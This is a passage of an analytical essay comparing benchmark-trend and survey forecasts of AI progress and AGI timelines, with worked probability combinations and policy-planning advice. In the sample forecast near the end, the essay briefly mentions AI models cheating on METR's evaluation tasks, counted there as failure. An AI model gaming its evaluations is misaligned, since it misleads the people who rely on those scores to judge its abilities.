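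These two cases don't show how often such predictions fail, because people remember them for how badly they went wrong. But both were about whole jobs in which mistakes can kill, and no benchmark could show whether AI could do either job. Forecasters who judge AI by its test scores could make the same mistake about other professions.

### From this record to a date for AGI

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proved too early but not too late. A prediction that AGI would exist by 2000 has failed, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2050 is too late. Benchmark forecasts can turn out to be too early or too late within a year. This difference is one problem with concluding that experts underestimate AI and that AGI will therefore come sooner than they say.

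The benchmark results are also not fully independent. If the four AI outcomes in the XPT were unrelated, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But one cause, such as faster progress in language models generally, could have produced all four. Together they might then be little stronger evidence than a single outcome, which would favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1. The later misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue may also share a cause, since they all happened while AI was improving faster than before.

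How skilled forecasters appear also depends on which questions are scored. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 of 111 questions had clear outcomes by June 2023. Some questions had horizons of more than six years, so the early results probably over-represent short-range forecasts, which are the least like a forecast of AGI. One published analysis gave Metaculus forecasters a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than guessing, but *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found that this figure came from a small subset. On the full set of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, the forecasters clearly beat simple baselines.

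Benchmark questions favour trend methods because benchmarks have past scores to extend, a clear scoring rule, and companies that train their models to do well on them. An event such as AI outperforming strong professionals in every desk job has none of these. A method that predicts next year's FrontierMath score well may predict that event no better than other methods, or even worse if it ignores skills that no benchmark measures.

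Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The AI Digest survey is a closer test because it covers when people expect HLMI, not just risks. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well at forecasting 2025 as people who expected it later, though the later group did slightly better.

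People may agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards AGI, which better forecasts of the scores wouldn't settle.

The LEAP experts' forecast for the 80% horizon implied a doubling time of 216 days. If the true figure is 122 days, progress takes 56% as long as they expected. As a rough calculation, shortening the whole 24-year wait for their AGI date of 2050 to 56% of its length would move the date to around 2040. If only half of the wait depends on the kind of progress that benchmarks measure, the date becomes about 2045, and if none of it does, the date stays at 2050. Past scores don't show which of these corrections is right.

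## Comparing and combining the two kinds of forecast

Two forecasts disagree only if they give different probabilities for the same event, under the same conditions and with the same information. A reader can check this in four steps:

1. Restate both forecasts for one event. If nobody has forecast that event by both methods, look for people who have forecast both events.
2. Remove any conditions, or apply the same ones to both forecasts, and compare medians with medians.
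3. Find out what each forecaster knew. If the trend uses newer data than the experts had, recalculate it from the older data.
4. Ask what difference remains and what could explain it.

Forecasts that seem to cover the same event may define it differently. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* seems to match a LEAP question about 8-hour software tasks, but it counts only an Anthropic model on the scale of Claude Opus 4, so another company could reach the target without resolving the question. Forecasters also replace their own milestones. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, but the AI Futures Project now forecasts the Automated Coder instead, so its dates from 2025 and 2026 may differ partly because the definition changed.

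80,000 Hours lists three groups as having used the same definition of AGI, the four tests from Metaculus. The superforecasters in the 2022 XPT gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records, gave the same chance by about 2029, and in January 2025 Metaculus users gave it by 2027. But according to Hadshar, the XPT asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so the superforecasters were probably forecasting something else. The two-decade gap is therefore probably not due only to different forecasters and a few years of news.

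Even a single group's forecasts can change within months, so their dates matter in a comparison. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the forecast from the AI Futures Project's model had moved into the 2030s for autonomous coding and to 2034 for superintelligence. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. Comparing the January article with a survey from May would have made the two sides look closer than they were.

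### One panel, two targets

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 comes close to a controlled experiment, because the same people dated a benchmark result and AGI within the same three weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Their dates for AGI were 2050 and 2047, so changing the target moved the date by 20 years for experts and 19 for superforecasters.

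The 20-year gap between the experts' median dates for 8-hour tasks (2030) and AGI (2050) is an underestimate, because the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, their median for AGI is around 2057, about 27 years after their date for 8-hour tasks. Besides being harder to achieve, LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists.

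The difference in target probably explains fewer than 20 of the 22 years between Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and LEAP's 2050. An Automated Coder has to do far more than 8-hour tasks, so the panel would probably date it after 2030, though presumably before AGI. If the panel said 2035, for example, the difference in target would account for 15 years of the gap, and differences in people, methods and conditions would account for the other six or seven. The institute could find out by asking its panel when it expects an Automated Coder.

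### One target, two methods

We can also compare the methods on the 8-hour target. On 8 May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview, which is 1.37 doublings short of 8 hours (log₂(8 / 3.1)). At 122 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 8 hours 167 days later, on 22 October 2026.

That comparison is unfair to the panel, because many panelists had probably answered before 8 May. The best horizon when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. From there, reaching eight hours takes 2.42 doublings, or 295 days, which gives February 2027. These are the differences, with the panel's years taken as the middle of the year:

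| What changes | Forecasts compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Experts: 8-hour tasks in 2030, AGI in 2050 | 20 years |
| Target | Superforecasters: 8-hour tasks in 2028, AGI in 2047 | 19 years |
| People | 8-hour tasks: superforecasters in 2028, the public in 2037 | 9 years |
| Method | 8-hour tasks: trend in February 2027, experts in 2030 | 3.4 years |
| Method | 8-hour tasks: trend in February 2027, superforecasters in 2028 | 1.4 years |
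| Information | 8-hour tasks: trend with and without the Mythos result | Under 4 months |

The date predicted by the trend is more trustworthy than most extrapolations. METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and eight hours is well below that limit. Nguyen and Fithian also found that for tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

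The experts' forecast that AI will reach an eight-hour horizon in mid-2030 is hard to reconcile with their other answers. They expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implies a doubling every 216 days. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. To reach it in mid-2030 instead, each doubling after 2026 would have to take about 1,030 days, nearly five times as long.

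Some experts may expect such a slowdown. Or perhaps nobody held both views, since the two figures are medians of separate answers. The wording explains little of the discrepancy. "Eight hours or more" is harder than exactly eight hours, since on a curve like the Mythos preview's, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at 8 hours would succeed 69% of the time at 16. But even requiring 80% at 16 hours adds only one doubling.

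By November 2026 the best 80% horizon was probably between 7 and 10 hours, although that estimate comes from a new set of tasks. The date predicted from the trend for this target therefore looks much more accurate than the panel's.

### What remains in dispute

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In a 2025 LEAP survey, experts all answered the same question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

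One dispute is whether the trends will last. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best recent evidence that they will, at least for a while. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration to the use of AI in research, and saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months. But METR was very uncertain about both conclusions, and acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period it used for comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

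Sceptics expect current methods to run into limits. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the supply of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data might replace it, but nobody knows how well. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models improve on unfamiliar kinds of problem as well as on benchmarks, the sceptics' case will be weaker.

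Another dispute is about how much benchmarks differ from real work. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He writes that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

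Naam and METR may both be right. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed applies to well-defined tasks, and AI could be improving much more slowly at work that a program can't score. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures in the same detail, so his evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic's progress has sped up.

People also disagree about how quickly companies will adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did better work on tasks within the model's abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Companies need time to learn which tasks are which, and regulation and liability can delay adoption further. But a much more capable AI might help companies adopt it. Different views on the speed of adoption can shift a forecast for transformative AI by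 decades. Adoption speed matters much less for LEAP's AGI, which only has to be on sale, and doesn't affect benchmark scores.

### A worked combination

Forecasting a real event from a benchmark requires judging both how likely AI is to reach a given score and how likely the event is to follow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) states both judgements. According to the post, AI is unlikely to be 80% reliable on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and even if it reached that level, it would be unlikely to go on to fully automate AI research in the time left.

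The first judgement now looks as if it could narrowly prove right or wrong. Counting from 8 May 2026, if the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours doubled every 122 days, it would reach a work-month in early April 2028, about three months after the deadline. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach a work-month in October 2027, before the deadline. Faster progress on METR's tasks is much weaker evidence about the second judgement.

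Here is a combination with invented numbers. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will reach some benchmark target by the end of 2028. If it does, the forecaster gives a 30% chance that the real event will happen by the end of 2031, and if it doesn't, 5%. The overall chance of the event by then is

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

Suppose that a survey about exactly the same event gives 8%. The equal-weight average is (25% + 8%) / 2 = 16.5%. The odds are 1/3 and 8/92, and their geometric mean is 0.170, which gives 14.5%. The following table changes one input at a time:

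| Target met by 2028 | Event follows if target is met | Benchmark-based forecast | Average with survey | Geometric mean of odds with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 25% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 22.5% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| 90% | 30% | 27.5% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| 80% | 10% | 9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 57% | 32.5% | 25.3% |

A slightly steeper trend might raise the chance of meeting the target from 80% to 90%, which adds only 2.5 points to the benchmark-based forecast. Raising the link between score and event from 30% to 70% adds 32 points. Each percentage point added to the link raises the forecast by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for each point added to the chance of meeting the target. A forecaster with limited time should therefore gather evidence about how AI performs in real work rather than refine the doubling time.

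### Weights and shared information

Equal weights are conventional when nobody knows which source is better. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give expertise in AI relative to forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* doesn't provide one either, because experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

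In the example, the combined forecast is 20.8% if the benchmark-based forecast gets three-quarters of the weight and 12.3% if it gets one-quarter. The choice of weights therefore matters much less than the link from benchmark score to event. Forecasters can reasonably give trends most of the weight for next year's benchmark scores, which trends have a record of predicting, and less for an event such as AGI.

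Expert and benchmark-based forecasts share a lot of information, so they can also share errors, which no weighting of the two can correct. LEAP's panelists answered questions about METR's results, and the AI Futures Project builds its models on the same results. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) commented on how much everyone was relying on METR's horizons, saying that they are "only one data set" and might not imply what people think.

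Shared information also changes how much an agreement between forecasts is worth. Suppose that two forecasters both start with a 10% chance of some event, look at evidence and end up at 25%. If their evidence was completely separate, someone who trusts both should multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds:

(1/3 × 1/3) / (1/9) = 1, or a 50% chance.

If they looked at the same evidence, the answer is still 25%. Real forecasts are somewhere in between. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. This weakens their argument, so the shift probably deserves less confidence than the number of methods suggests.

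### When to keep the forecasts apart

The average of two forecasts for different events isn't a forecast of either. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is for an Automated Coder and LEAP's date of 2050 is for AGI, so their midpoint, 2039, doesn't estimate when either will arrive.

Even for one event, an average can hide why people disagree. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers may learn more from the assumptions about progress behind the dates. People they call scaling maximalists expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think AGI needs new ideas, and their dates range from the 2030s to after 2050. Economic sceptics may expect capable AI soon but think the economy will change slowly. If one view points to AGI in 2030 and another to 2055, the average of about 2042 is a poor date to plan around because it isn't especially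 likely under either view.

A single probability is still useful if a decision depends on it. Suppose that a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the event in the worked example happened. Considering only the expected cost, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of the event is above 10%. It is not worth buying at the survey's 8%, but it is at 25%, 16.5% or 14.5%, so the buyer has to decide how to combine the forecasts. If the precaution cost $5 million, it would be worth buying even at 8%, and the buyer would not need to choose weights.

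80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane is going to explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus isn't a reason to do nothing.

### How to report a forecast

A useful forecast includes a definition, at least two dates with probabilities, any conditions, the date of its information and the evidence that would change it. Here is an invented example that uses the numbers from the worked combination:

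As of 1 December 2026, AGI as LEAP defines it has a 25% chance of existing by the end of 2031 and a 50% chance by the end of 2042. These figures allow for wars, regulation and the possibility that AGI never arrives. They assume an 80% chance that AI reaches an 80% time horizon of one work-month on METR's November 2026 tasks, with cheating counted as failure, by the end of 2028. The 25% will rise to 30% if AI reaches that target in time and fall to 5% if it doesn't.

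The last two sentences are update triggers. Missing the target would lower the forecast by 20 points, but reaching it would raise the forecast by only 5, because the forecaster already thinks AI has an 80% chance of reaching it. The expected changes cancel out (0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20). If they didn't, the forecaster would expect the forecast to rise or fall on average, and should adjust it now.

The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic shows why it helps to write triggers in advance. TheZvi reports that it persuaded many people to shorten their timelines. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about 2. An outside investigation is better evidence than a company's own claims, so TheZvi is too harsh in arguing that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake earlier because the companies had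 already been describing the same acceleration. But someone who had written down in January how far a speedup of 2 would move their forecast could now show that they weren't just following the crowd.

Triggers for revising plans need to be as precise as resolution criteria. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider longer timelines when AI can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" on its own, but they don't give a success rate. On the Mythos preview's curve, the 80% horizon is 2.4 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If each doubling takes 122 days, a planner who requires 50% success and one who requires 80% could act on the same trigger almost ten months apart.

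Sarma and colleagues also caution against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that seemed difficult, and governments didn't change course dramatically after any one of these results. A more realistic trigger would commit people to reviewing their plans by a certain date.

### Acting on a range of dates

Although language models drafted most of the report by Sarma and colleagues, readers can judge the reasoning behind its advice on planning for themselves.

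The report recommends starting with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and tracking what they can do. When planning for security, governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than developing tests for it sooner than necessary.

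Even a labour policy that waits for measured effects needs early preparation, because governments take years to pass laws and set up retraining programmes.

Sarma and colleagues also give reasons not to plan only for the earliest dates. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. If nobody considered these drawbacks, the possibility of a catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending. But some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, many of the recommended preparations won't be ready in time, which is an argument for starting with the quickest ones.

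Forecasts would also be more useful to governments if they were conditional on government policy. If forecasters estimated a 20% chance of a serious AI accident without mandatory safety tests and a 15% chance with them, a minister could compare the cost of testing with the value of reducing the risk by five percentage points, which isn't possible with a single estimate of 20%.
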